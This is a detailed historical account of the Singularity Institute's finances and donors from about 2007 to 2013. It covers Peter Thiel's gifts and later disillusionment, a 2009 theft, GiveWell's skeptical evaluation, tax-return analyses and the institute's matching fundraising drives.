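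In the 2007 drive, one or two large gifts could use up much of the matching fund. In 2010, only the first $1,000 of each guest's gift counted towards the match, so Thiel would contribute much only if many people gave. Gifts of that size also count in full towards the public support test, so the evening could help the institute pass it, which Thiel's own large gifts made harder.

Thiel acknowledged that the eight agendas might strike ordinary people as "really weird and really strange". He distinguished "extensive" technology, which copies what already works, from "intensive" technology, which makes the best existing things dramatically better. He argued that intensive technology will look odd because nobody has done it before. This explains why a donor might tolerate odd projects, but it doesn't help tell good ones from bad, and the $1,000 limit was the same for all eight groups.

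The offer overlapped with the Tallinn–Evans challenge, which opened on 21 December, so the institute had two donation matches running for the last days of the year.

### How much Thiel gave

In the early 2011 interview, staff told Karnofsky that the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. On these rough figures, Thiel gave between 36 and 50 per cent of the total. After the interview the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, supplied an exact figure of $631,794 for gross receipts in 2009 and said that 2010 would be higher, but she and Karnofsky agreed to leave the other estimates unchanged.

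| Period | From Thiel | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | $100,000 | Reports of the challenge, and the institute in later conversation |
| 2007 | $125,000 | Apparently the institute's tax return for 2009 |
| Year to early 2011 | About $250,000 | Staff estimate given to Karnofsky |
| All years | $1,627,000 | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's donor list |

The first three sums come to $475,000. The remaining $1,152,000 or so must have arrived mainly in 2008 and 2009 or after early 2011. Thiel also offered a three-to-one match in 2013. The institute lists the total under the Thiel Foundation, though it presumably includes his personal gifts. The total is almost equal to the $1,631,447 listed for Tallinn.

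Besides money, Thiel gave the institute a prominent endorsement. When Karnofsky said that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn as the two most notable who did. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was still unconvinced, but he thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

### What he thought he was funding

In recent talks Thiel has described the institute of the 2000s as a group that wanted to move fast. At the Oxford Union he said that it had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and that its members thought they needed to progress faster while being a little careful. He remembers people being hopeful about AI in those years, even if they had misgivings about biotechnology or nuclear power. By his account, they knew that a machine as clever as a human might be dangerous and meant to work hard to make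 it friendly.

Biographies of Thiel give a similar impression. His author page at Cato Unbound, a libertarian magazine, has one from 2008 or later that describes the Singularity Institute as an organisation that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence". A speaker's biography that SMU, a university in Dallas, used for its 2014–15 season credits him with funding the institute's "artificial intelligence research". Neither mentions danger. Such biographies usually come from the speaker's office, so these may reflect how Thiel's staff understood the gift, or they may leave out danger only because they are short. The SMU biography was out of date, since the institute had changed its name by then.

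Thiel said something different at the time. In the 2007 pledge he called the ideas of a singularity and Friendly AI powerful and "relevant now", and said he supported the institute because it was making unique contributions to both. The announcement of the pledge also mentioned "the opportunity and the risk". He therefore knew that safety was part of the work he was funding.

He was also right that the institute planned to build something. The 2007 challenge was supposed to pay for work on self-improving systems. Even in early 2011, staff told Karnofsky they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, and that the project could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team.

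The word "accelerationist" fits much less well. By 2004, before Thiel's first gift, the institute had already decided not to start a risky project without proof that it would do good. In 2011, when Thiel was providing more than a third of its income, staff told Karnofsky that they were wary of patents and commercial products, because spreading knowledge that helps build advanced AI could work against their mission. An organisation that wanted AI as soon as possible would have had no reason to hold such work back. Thiel had funded people who hoped to build a very powerful AI and were willing to wait until they could do so safely, though he seems to have remembered their ambition more clearly than their willingness to wait.

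### Why he turned away

Thiel dates his disappointment to about 2015. At the Oxford Union, he recalled meeting many of the same people again that year and feeling that they were no longer pushing AI as fast as before. He said the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". It had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, to something like Luddism, the wish to stop new technology.

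Thiel had told much the same story two months earlier, on 4 November, in a talk that Stanford (2022) billed as "The End of the Future", where he described his involvement as peripheral. That understated his role, since he had provided more than a third of the institute's income in at least one year, but it may fairly describe how much time he had spent on it.

In both talks Thiel cited an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky as confirmation. In it, Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend) or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel treated this as the end point of a decline he had noticed seven years earlier.

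The post cannot be the reason he stopped giving, because it appeared long after he had drifted away. There was no sign of a break in 2013, when he offered his three-to-one match. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript of a podcast interview, says in its introduction that he also spoke that year at the first summit of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The introduction's writer thought he had not been very active in those circles in the decade since. The change therefore came between 2013 and 2015, and Thiel's explanation of it dates from at least seven years later, when he was already a public critic of the people he had funded.

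Thiel's complaint that the institute had grown gloomier is accurate. But the changing aims on its tax returns between 2007 and 2013 show that much of its move away from building AI happened while he was funding it.

Thiel also had business reasons to prefer fast AI development. According to the same introduction, he was a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in DeepMind, two of the companies that later led the field. These investments gave him a stake in technology that his former grantees now wanted to slow down, though they don't make his account false.

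### The replies, and a later quarrel

Members of the community Thiel described in his Oxford talk responded to it. The Less Wrong post *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* criticized him for offering no direct argument against AI risk and for badly misquoting a paper by Nick Bostrom, but added that it was useful to know how outsiders saw the subject. One reader sided with Thiel, finding the alarm excessive and wanting engineers to keep building and deal with harmful side effects as they appeared. Another replied that the same argument could defend further work on nuclear weapons or experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

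The complaint about missing arguments is fair, and Thiel had partly conceded it. At Stanford he said that the danger had perhaps always been part of the logic of the AI programme, because nobody with a superhuman AI could ever know that it was aligned. He said people had avoided this "very deep problem" for twenty years. This is close to Yudkowsky's view. A post on the blog New Savanna suggested a failure of nerve as a possible reason for the change in mood, but cautioned that getting rich by backing technology companies does not imply deep insight into the future.

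In an August 2024 interview with the comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan, Thiel said that he liked neither effective altruists nor Luddites, but "man, I think this time around they are winning the arguments". He thought the public found the frightening story about AI far more compelling than the hopeful one, and said that if the most positive story on offer was that humans were headed for the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. But he rejected the proposed remedy, global control of computing power, which sounded to him "even worse" than the AI race it was supposed to restrain.

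He later put that objection in religious terms. *EA as Antichrist* summarises his view that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant world state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. In a private lecture on 15 September 2025, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings that the Washington Post obtained and Gizmodo quoted. He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, who was by then calling for an international treaty to halt the race to build superintelligence.

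## Theft, tax filings and outside scrutiny, 2009–2012

In 2009 the Singularity Institute lost $118,803 to theft, almost as much as Thiel had given it in 2007. Many supporters seem to have learned of the loss only in the spring of 2011, when Brandon Reinhart went through the institute's tax returns to decide whether to become a donor. He decided to give. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who was considering a similar question at about the same time, eventually advised people not to donate.

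### The theft

In December 2009 police arrested a contractor on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. A local crime report put the institute's loss at $51,000, less than half the figure on the tax return. A reader of Reinhart's first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), noticed the gap and guessed that the theft was larger than first known. This is the most likely explanation, because the institute could not have completed its 2009 return until after the year ended.

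Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, emailed supporters that month. One supporter recalled him writing that the institute had trusted this person, who had taken advantage of that trust, and that the legal action limited what he could say. People close to the institute discussed the case again in 2011, but none of them said how the theft was discovered.

The institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing. According to a comment on Reinhart's final version, it wanted a reputation that would deter other insiders from stealing. Donors had less to read as a result, because civil complaints are normally public. In spring 2011 the case was still in criminal court and most of the money was still missing. Another commenter later recalled hearing from the institute, in 2011 or 2012, that a trial was scheduled.

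The institute does not seem to have announced a verdict or a repayment. Its tax returns suggest that it got little back in the next few years. ProPublica's figures show no "other revenue" for 2010, 2011 or 2012, and only $3,079 for 2013. A large repayment would probably have appeared under that heading, though an accountant could have put it under another.

The loss was serious for an organisation of this size. Karnofsky (2012) compared it with the year's budget of $541,080, and it equalled 22 per cent of annual spending. The institute took in $631,794 in 2009, so without the theft it would have finished the year with a surplus of about $90,700. The theft turned that into a deficit of about $28,000. Figures in the 2010 return imply that the institute started that year with about $169,600, enough for less than four months at the 2009 rate of spending. With the stolen money, it would have had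 enough for more than six months.

Some readers also worried about the security of the institute's research. One argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, so an institute that hoped to do dangerous research in secret should have far better security. Another replied that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from the institute's other activities, and that people more often criticised him for being too secretive about it. That reply may address the worry about code, but it would not have reassured donors that their money was safe.

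### New controls and a board of donors

The contractor had needed access to the accounts for the job, and the institute had not supervised it closely enough. By the spring of 2011, according to a comment on Reinhart's draft, only the president and the chief operating officer seemed to have full access. Board members could view transactions online at any time and reviewed them at their monthly meetings.

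Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011, later wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that the institute had also consolidated its bank accounts and that three or four people regularly checked them. He gave much of the credit to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, whom the institute had hired in December 2009, the month of the arrest.

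Most of these measures make a theft easier to notice after it has happened. One reader asked whether the institute should also require two people to approve any large payment, such as one above $5,000 or $10,000. That rule would have made it much harder for one person to take the money.

By 2011 the board consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, according to a commenter who did not name the donors. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had stayed on as directors when their money ran out in 2002, must therefore have left, and Ray Kurzweil, who joined in 2007, presumably had too. One of the three donors may have been Edwin Evans, who had donated since at least 2004 and was chairman by 2014.

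Donors now had a majority of the votes. This was a clear advantage after a theft, because people who have given their own money to a charity have a good reason to read its bank statements. It also helped with an older difficulty over paying directors. In 2002 the institute had refused to pay Yudkowsky from general donations because he was a director. In 2011 he and Vassar were still both directors and employees, but three donors who took no salary could outvote them on pay.

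But everyone on the board was a donor or an employee. The three donors already believed in the institute enough to give it large sums, so they were unlikely to ask whether it deserved the money at all, which left that question to outsiders.

### GiveWell's first judgment

Karnofsky had reached a provisional view before he interviewed the institute's staff. In *Singularity Summit*, a GiveWell blog post from June 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He had read the institute's supporters online and talked to Vassar, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

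Some readers argued that if human extinction is possible, even a small reduction in the risk is worth more than anything an ordinary charity can do. The philosopher Nick Beckstead considered a project with a one in ten million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, it would lower the risk by one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about seven lives, without counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve a reduction of that size.

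He compared such a donation to a vote. In some American states, a voter has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, but few people would call voting irrational for that reason.

Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if someone had worked out the odds properly, but that nobody had any real basis for estimating them in the institute's case. He called this a "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify paying.

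Beckstead answered that people can often be confident that a probability is above some minimum without knowing the exact probability. Karnofsky could not name a minimum for the institute's chance of success. The comparison with voting is weakest here, because anyone can estimate the odds of a tied election from polls and the number of voters. The institute's odds depended on whether its theory was right and whether its staff were good enough, and no comparable data existed for either.

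When Karnofsky raised the supporters' argument in an interview in February 2011, the institute's staff said that others might use it on their behalf but that they did not use it themselves. Both sides therefore agreed that a donor should give only if the institute was likely to do its job well.

### The interview of February 2011

The interview, mainly with Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, is the best account of the institute's running costs at the time. The staff told Karnofsky that it spent around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon, a research fellow, $36,000.

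The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The institute covered fellows' living costs, and three people, including Murray, received another $1,500 a month. Staff said the programme had almost paid for itself in donations, so it was a way of finding donors as well as researchers. Together, the four salaries and the programme cost about $406,000 a year, most of the budget.

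The institute's return for 2010 shows expenses of $644,669, well above the staff's figure. But the return includes the cost of the Singularity Summit, which ticket sales and sponsorship roughly covered. Subtracting the $158,891 the institute earned from its programmes that year leaves about $486,000. The staff may have left the Summit out of their figure.

The staff also seem to have underestimated the institute's income, which they put at $500,000 to $700,000 for the past year. The 2010 return shows $756,002 in contributions alone. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in 2010, he gave 33 per cent of the contributions and 27 per cent of total revenue. Those are large shares for one donor, but smaller than the staff's rough figures implied.

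Karnofsky then asked about the institute's room for more funding, GiveWell's term for whether a charity could use additional money well. The staff said they had no immediate plans for substantially more money. They liked to have a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire, and they were thinking about better living and working space. Vassar also had an idea for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of confusing research on subjects such as diet. It needed money, but it might not be part of the institute.

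This was an unusual and candid answer from a charity. Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still wondered whether to tell existing donors to keep supporting it or to stop, which he called a "hold" or a "sell", using stock analysts' terms.

Karnofsky leaned towards scepticism because he saw little evidence that this was the right team. He wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as well-regarded publications or commercially useful software. The staff accepted this as a fair view for an outsider and said they were trying to publish more in academic journals. He remained unconvinced after a long conversation with Jaan Tallinn later that year (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

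### Reinhart reads the tax returns

Reinhart had promised to pay for somebody to attend the institute's short camp on rationality, and he wondered whether to give more. He had no connection with the institute and had never donated to it. Another Less Wrong user had suggested evaluating charities by reading their tax filings, so he downloaded eight years of the institute's. He posted a draft on 25 April 2011 and an expanded version about a week later.

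In the draft, he wrote that he had been "off base on all counts" about the institute's finances. He had expected the institute and its conference, the Summit, to lose money, but the institute usually took in more than it spent and the Summit was roughly breaking even. In the final version, he reported that the Summit had made a surplus in 2010. He had guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, and the actual figure was somewhat higher. He had also guessed that small donations from enthusiasts paid for most of the work, but most of the money came from Thiel and a few other large donors.

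Two of these findings worried him: the institute had less than a year's expenses in reserve, and losing any major donor would force it to cut back. He thought it should build up a full year's reserve, and he wanted its budget to become larger than any one donor's yearly gift. Members of the institute told him that 2010 had been its best year so far in both the number of donors and the number of donations.

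Reinhart's first draft put Yudkowsky's pay at almost $180,000, about twice the actual amount. The 2009 tax return listed $95,550 as his compensation. Its section on the year's programmes listed $83,934 in expenses, beside a note that he had finished a long series of essays for Less Wrong. Reinhart mistook these expenses for a separate payment for the essays and added the two figures.

Readers were appalled, and one called it the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute. Another calculated that each dollar donated would add 28 cents to the pay of a man on $180,000. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary, and Reinhart realised he had counted some of the money twice. He corrected the figure the same day and apologised. Even $95,550 was too high, because it included the extra month's pay. One reader who had believed the larger figure gave the institute $10,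 partly as a penance.

Amateurs can easily misread these forms, as Reinhart did, but mistakes made in public can be corrected quickly. If he had kept his notes private, he might have decided against donating because of a payment that never happened.

People still disagreed about whether the correct figure was reasonable. Reinhart thought it was, because a software developer of Yudkowsky's ability could have earned more in industry. One reader proposed that the institute employ its leaders half-time and let them work ordinary jobs for the rest of the week, which would show their market value. Others objected that a programmer's wage would be a poor measure of the value of AI safety research, and that splitting the week would damage the research.

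In his final version, Reinhart suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper, since researchers would have to accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere. A reader of the draft had already proposed Thailand, not entirely seriously. Another replied that staff needed to meet donors, board members and collaborators in the United States, and that flights and lost time would cost more than the move saved. Later, under the same draft, another reader pointed out that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, began to receive gifts of millions of dollars after it moved from Florida to San Francisco. The institute's high rents and salaries were likewise partly a cost of raising money.

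Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged, though he had not yet chosen an amount. He thought the institute used its money efficiently, because it had expanded its programmes while paying its officers less. He also believed the Summit made a strange subject more respectable at almost no cost. He worried that people who cared about AI risk would each wait for somebody else to act, so he urged donors to say publicly that they had given, and why.

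These are reasons to think that the institute was not wasting money, but they are much weaker evidence about the quality of its research. Reinhart wrote that "tax documents can only tell us so much" and asked how donors would be able to judge the core research in the years ahead. That was also Karnofsky's main doubt. They disagreed mostly about whether to give while waiting for better evidence, which Reinhart was willing to do and Karnofsky was not.

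### The accounts for 2009 to 2011

Reinhart's description can be checked against later tax returns. The figures for 2010 and 2011 come from ProPublica. The 2009 figures are less complete. Revenue for that year is the gross receipts figure that Willey gave Karnofsky, spending is the budget he cited in 2012, and the year-end balance follows from the 2010 return.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
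| Total revenue | $631,794 | $914,898 | $946,356 |
| Contributions | – | $756,002 | $664,211 |
| Programme income, mainly the Summit | – | $158,891 | $282,134 |
| Spending | $541,080 | $644,669 | $955,744 |
| Officers' pay | – | $201,200 | $293,547 |
| Net assets at year end | about $169,600 | $439,831 | $430,443 |

The institute recovered from the theft within a year. It finished 2010 with a surplus of $270,229, more than twice what it had lost, and enough reserves to cover about eight months of spending at that year's rate.

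In 2011 contributions fell by 12 per cent while spending rose by 48 per cent. Total revenue still grew slightly, because programme income more than offset the fall in contributions. The institute ended the year with a deficit of only $9,388, but its reserves now covered little more than five months of spending. That was further from Reinhart's target of a full year than when he wrote.

Officers' pay also rose by nearly half in 2011, ending the decline that Reinhart had praised. Salaries as a whole accounted for about $119,000 of the $311,000 increase in spending. Much of the rest probably went to the Summit and a rationality camp planned to last about ten weeks that summer.

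The institute was hiring again by September 2011, when it took on Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman as researchers and Louie Helm as director of development. Vassar, who was starting a medical company, kept the title of president but gave up his salary at his own suggestion. Muehlhauser replaced him in running the institute within nine months of first contacting it.

Muehlhauser later said he earned $48,000 a year for about 60 hours a week, or roughly $15 an hour. He said most of the staff earned $36,000 when he arrived. He argued that lower pay would be a false economy, because he would spend hours on buses instead of taking a taxi and getting back to work. A critic replied that the institute might get more done by paying less and hiring more people. Muehlhauser's stronger argument was that he could not manage on less and would have to leave.

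### From no plans to a shortage

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. Ten months later, in December 2011, Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that the institute wanted to write up the technical problems of Friendly AI in detail, but that this took researchers and funding, and "we're short on both".

He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting to be written. The ideas existed in blog posts, emails and people's heads, and the institute needed somebody to write them up. When asked what the institute would do with $100 million, he said it would probably make its case to the world's leading mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and AI researchers, and offer jobs to any it could persuade.

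The two statements can be reconciled. In February the staff had no particular people in mind to hire. By December Muehlhauser had a list of work, but he spent far more of the video appealing for writers than for money, and repeatedly gave out his email address. More donations would have helped only if he could find people who understood the subject and wrote well. His plan for $100 million was a sketch, and he admitted that working out how to spend that much would itself be a big project.

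In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote under GiveWell's old post that, as he understood the interview, the institute had implied that it had no room for more funding. Its representatives had since implied that it did, but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail. Murray and Willey had reviewed his notes on the interview before publication and corrected several points, but neither had changed the answer about funding.

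### Karnofsky's advice to donors

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on Less Wrong. Much of it concerns the theory of Friendly AI, which he thought more likely to be irrelevant than useful, and possibly harmful. He also advised donors that, at that point, withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than giving.

He did not want the institute to lose all its funding, but he wrote that the case for giving it some was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. He considered reducing extinction risks a promising field for philanthropy, so he did not want donors to abandon the cause. He suggested that they put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where donors can recommend grants later and usually take their tax deduction immediately. If the fund had "existential risk" in its name, everyone would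 know what the money was for.

The advice was meant to give the institute an incentive to improve by showing it that money was available if it did. If it failed to improve, a better organisation might appear and receive the money instead. Karnofsky rejected the common argument that, because nobody else was doing the work, people who cared about AI risk had to support the institute.

Some of his reasons concerned financial management. He thought a theft so large relative to the budget pointed to a major failure in hiring, financial controls, or both. He was almost as bothered that, more than two years later, he had seen no satisfactory official explanation of what had happened or the status of the case.

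Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute's famous supporters. He had found no public statement in which Thiel or Kurzweil agreed with its specific views, and he suspected that both disagreed. He thought they might have supported it because of the Summit, or because they liked ambitious technology in general. Thiel had praised the institute's work on Friendly AI in 2007, but only briefly, in a fundraising announcement. Thiel's later complaints about the institute suggest that Karnofsky's guess about him was fairly accurate.

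Muehlhauser saw a draft and agreed with much of the criticism, especially about the institute's past competence. In his first reply, he described improvements that had sped up since September 2011 and wrote that they "would not and could not have happened without more funding" than in earlier years.

A reader challenged this, pointing out that many of the improvements had cost very little and that others had cost less than things the institute had paid for earlier, such as Ben Goertzel's AI research and apartments in central Berkeley for visiting fellows. Muehlhauser's account supports the reader's point. He had no management experience, and he said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

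Yudkowsky then gave a different account of the role of money. He wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said the institute survived until it found Muehlhauser because it had enough money to take risks, including paying him well before anyone knew he would become director.

This is the best argument against Karnofsky's advice. If donors had held back in 2010 until the institute was well run, it might not have been able to keep the person who later improved it. But the same history also supports Karnofsky. For years donors paid for an organisation that neglected cheap, well-known management methods, and their steady support gave it little reason to look for them. One commenter wrote that an honest message would thank donors for funding the institute until it "stumbled across" competent people.

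The institute's total income shows no sign that donors followed the advice. Contributions rose 51 per cent, from $664,211 in 2011 to $1,006,055 in 2012, and rose again in 2013. But the 2012 figure includes several months of donations made before Karnofsky wrote his critique in May, as well as gifts for rationality training. Some readers may well have stopped giving without a visible effect on the totals, since one large donor can replace hundreds of small ones.

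The critique may have cost the institute more in gifts it never received. Karnofsky had written that he would probably try to raise money for the institute if somebody changed his mind, and some of GiveWell's followers had far more to give than most Less Wrong readers. He thanked Cari Tuna, among others, for comments on a draft. Tuna was then building up the foundation Good Ventures with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

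## Matching challenges and small donors, 2010–2012

Between early 2010 and January 2013, the Singularity Institute held six fundraising drives and met its target in each. Five were dollar-for-dollar matching challenges. The announcement of the other drive, which opened in December 2011, mentions no match.

| Drive | Target | Deadline | Matching donors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | $100,000 | 28 February 2010 | Apparently five | Target met |
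| Tallinn–Evans | $125,000 | 20 January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Target met; $250,000 with the match |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | 31 August 2011 | 19 names | Target met two days early; $250,000 with the match |
| Winter 2011–12 | $100,000 | 20 January 2012, later 20 February | None announced | $143,048.84 |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | 31 July 2012 | – | Target met, according to a donor |
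| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000 | 5 January 2013, later 20 January | Eight | Target met; $230,000 with the match |

The target in a matching challenge is the amount that donors other than the matching donors must give, so a drive that meets its target should raise twice that amount. If the matching donors always paid in full, the six drives raised about $1.37 million. The institute's tax returns for 2010 to 2012 show $2,426,268 in contributions, so the drives would account for a little over half. This share is approximate because the last drive ran into 2013.

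The institute extended the deadlines of both winter drives. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 by 20 January to pay for a new website, research papers and a larger Singularity Summit. The drive stayed open for another month, and 101 people gave an average of $1,416 each, according to MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012). A year later, the institute extended its next winter drive by 15 days from the original deadline of 5 January. That drive raised $230,000 for the institute's work in 2013, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013).

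The first of these winter drives was roughly on schedule, though it looked worse at the time. In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, an appeal for the institute on Less Wrong, Louie Helm told readers it was their last chance for a tax deduction in 2011. The drive had opened on 27 December, so it had raised a fifth of its target in at most five of its planned 25 days.

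The summer 2011 drive was slow until near the end. In the comments on the Less Wrong post *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success*, one donor recalled that the fund had held less than $30,000 about two weeks earlier, and another remembered something similar. If they were right, at least $95,000 arrived in the last two weeks. The approaching deadline may explain the jump, but one commenter wondered whether it had followed an announcement by Eliezer Yudkowsky about when new chapters of his Harry Potter fan fiction would appear.

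### The matching donors

Edwin Evans, a donor since at least 2004, is on all four lists of matching donors. MIRI names him, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik as backers of a $100,000 match, apparently the one in early 2010. Joachim had also backed the 2004 match.

The list for summer 2011 is much longer. It includes Brian Cartmell and Rob Zahra, two of the three largest donors of 2007, and Luke Nosek, who had worked at PayPal with Peter Thiel. It also includes the company Quixey, Helm himself, and "Clippy", a Less Wrong user who posted as an AI that wants paperclips.

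The 19 backers put up an average of about $6,600 each, compared with an average of $62,500 for Tallinn and Evans the previous winter. The institute therefore stood to lose less if any one backer withdrew. A reader who gave $2,000 was pleased to see such a broad base of sponsors.

Six of the eight matching donors in winter 2012 had also matched donations in summer 2011. One of the two newcomers, Mihály Bárász, had spent a week in 2012 at a workshop on Friendly AI with Yudkowsky and two other researchers, according to MIRI, so he was helping to fund research he also took part in.

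### What small donors gave

Many donors reported their gifts in comments on Less Wrong, as Brandon Reinhart had urged. These comments show how people gave, but they are a poor guide to the typical donor, since the most committed were probably the most likely to post.

In early 2010, shortly before the deadline, an appeal on the site raised about $4,500 from 45 donors, an average of about $100 each. This covered more than a third of the $11,840 the institute still needed to reach its goal.

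The range was much wider in the thread *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*. One person gave $20, and another gave $30 to pay for a free dinner at a Less Wrong meetup in Melbourne. A programmer gave $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year. He had planned to live cheaply and work little, until companies offered to pay for something he had been giving away. His $130,000 equalled 13 per cent of the contributions on the institute's return for 2012. Another donor mailed a cheque for $20,000, excited that the institute planned to spend more of its money on research.

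Some people of ordinary means gave a large share of their income or savings. During the early 2010 drive, one donor reported giving 22.5 per cent of that year's gross income, and in 2011 another reported having given 26 per cent the year before. In the summer of 2011, a third gave $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account. A reader who would normally have discouraged this was relieved to learn that the donor had thought it through.

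Less Wrong users rewarded donors with karma, the points they give to comments they like. During the winter 2012 drive, one user noted that the $20,000 gift had earned 27 points, a $250 gift 13, and a $20 gift with a joke nine. Another defended this, arguing that if karma persuades people to give but doesn't affect how much, the best policy is to reward every donor. In the earlier thread *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a commenter had joked that the institute was making money from the site by selling karma.

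Competition was another motive. One donor was trying to overtake Tallinn on the institute's public list, to prove that "some random middle-class person" could do more good than the rich, but Tallinn kept pulling further ahead.

### Monthly gifts, employers and small payments

Monthly gifts had grown since 2004, when five people gave a combined $280 a month. In the winter of 2012, four people on Less Wrong mentioned monthly gifts of $1,000, $1,000, $500 and $100. Their combined $2,600 a month came to $31,200 a year, close to what Yudkowsky had said in 2002 it would cost a donor to support him. The $100 donor found monthly payments easier to afford than a lump sum and enjoyed being able to give more often. One of the $1,000 donors planned to put less into a retirement fund to give more, which another reader called a gamble.

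Some donors' employers also matched their gifts. Less Wrong readers mentioned Google and Microsoft, two of several large companies that match employees' donations to charity. Someone who gave $40 in 2012 looked forward to having it matched twice, by an employer and by the institute's backers. Employers' money was more clearly extra than the backers', because a company with a matching scheme pays only when an employee gives.

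The institute also tried to collect very small sums. In the spring of 2011 Helm asked readers of Reinhart's review to join the institute's page on Causes, a fundraising service on Facebook. The page was stuck at $9,606.01, and the institute ranked roughly 350th in popularity among causes there. Helm wanted to pass $10,000 partly for appearances. He knew that the institute raised most of its money elsewhere, but so did the other charities on the list, and people could see only the public total.

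Philanthroper, another website, collected one-dollar gifts. Ordinary card fees would have taken too much of each gift, so the site used a different payment company, which accepted only American bank accounts. The Less Wrong post *Singularity Institute featured on Philanthroper* asked readers in the United States to sign up anyway if they had trouble.

The Singularity Institute also had a credit card that passed a small share of each purchase on to the institute. In December 2011, the institute named promoting the card and applying for grants as two ways to diversify its funding. But a donor who charged a $500 gift to the card in 2012 estimated that the gift was worth about $505. At that rate, supporters would have had to spend $100,000 to raise $1,000.

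Donors outside the United States had more trouble. A card from a Hungarian bank failed during the winter 2012 drive, and the institute traced the fault to the donor's side. Canadians could still claim tax relief by giving through the Canadian branch, but the institute now preferred to receive their money directly. Luke Muehlhauser said it took a lot of effort to find good ways for the branch to spend money. He had asked the largest Canadian supporters to give to the American charity, and said they generally did.

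### What donors wanted to know

In early 2010, donors could give to the institute's general fund or to specific proposals, mostly for academic papers. By the end of the drive, the general fund had received $78,455 of the $100,000, and donors had earmarked the rest, about a fifth. One gave $500 for a paper on "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI might become vastly more capable in a very short time. A donor in India considered funding a paper on how many lives each dollar might save, but decided the institute was a better judge of where to put the money.

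By the end of 2011, some readers wanted a better account of how the institute would use new money. Under Helm's appeal, one commenter advised donors to read GiveWell's interview from that February, in which the institute's staff had said they had no immediate plans for more funding. Muehlhauser replied that the interview was old and that Jasen Murray's answers had not represented the institute's position well. Helm wrote that Murray ran only a summer programme for students, and compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. He believed that GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had picked Murray himself and had not shown the notes to anyone senior.

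Karnofsky then explained that he had asked Michael Vassar, the institute's president, whom to meet, and that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray. He added that Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had both sent corrections before publication. Helm thanked him and said he had not known these details. The exchange reflected poorly on the institute, because its fundraiser had publicly attacked a critic without asking his colleagues what they had told the critic.

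Another reader made the more practical complaint that the institute's list of plans began with the next Summit, which roughly paid for itself and so did not depend on extra gifts. The reader thought the list undersold the institute and volunteered a new appeal. Muehlhauser said the draft was good enough to edit if the institute decided to use it.

In December 2012 the institute and CFAR, by then independent, were both raising money. One reader had heard a rumour that the institute wanted people to give to CFAR instead. Yudkowsky answered that an extra dollar probably did somewhat more good at CFAR, which was young and had very little money. But the institute had already given CFAR money and would probably lend it more, so he thought flipping a coin would be close to his own view. Muehlhauser advised people to support whichever organisation excited them more. The reader gave $250 to the institute,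 and others gave to CFAR or to both.

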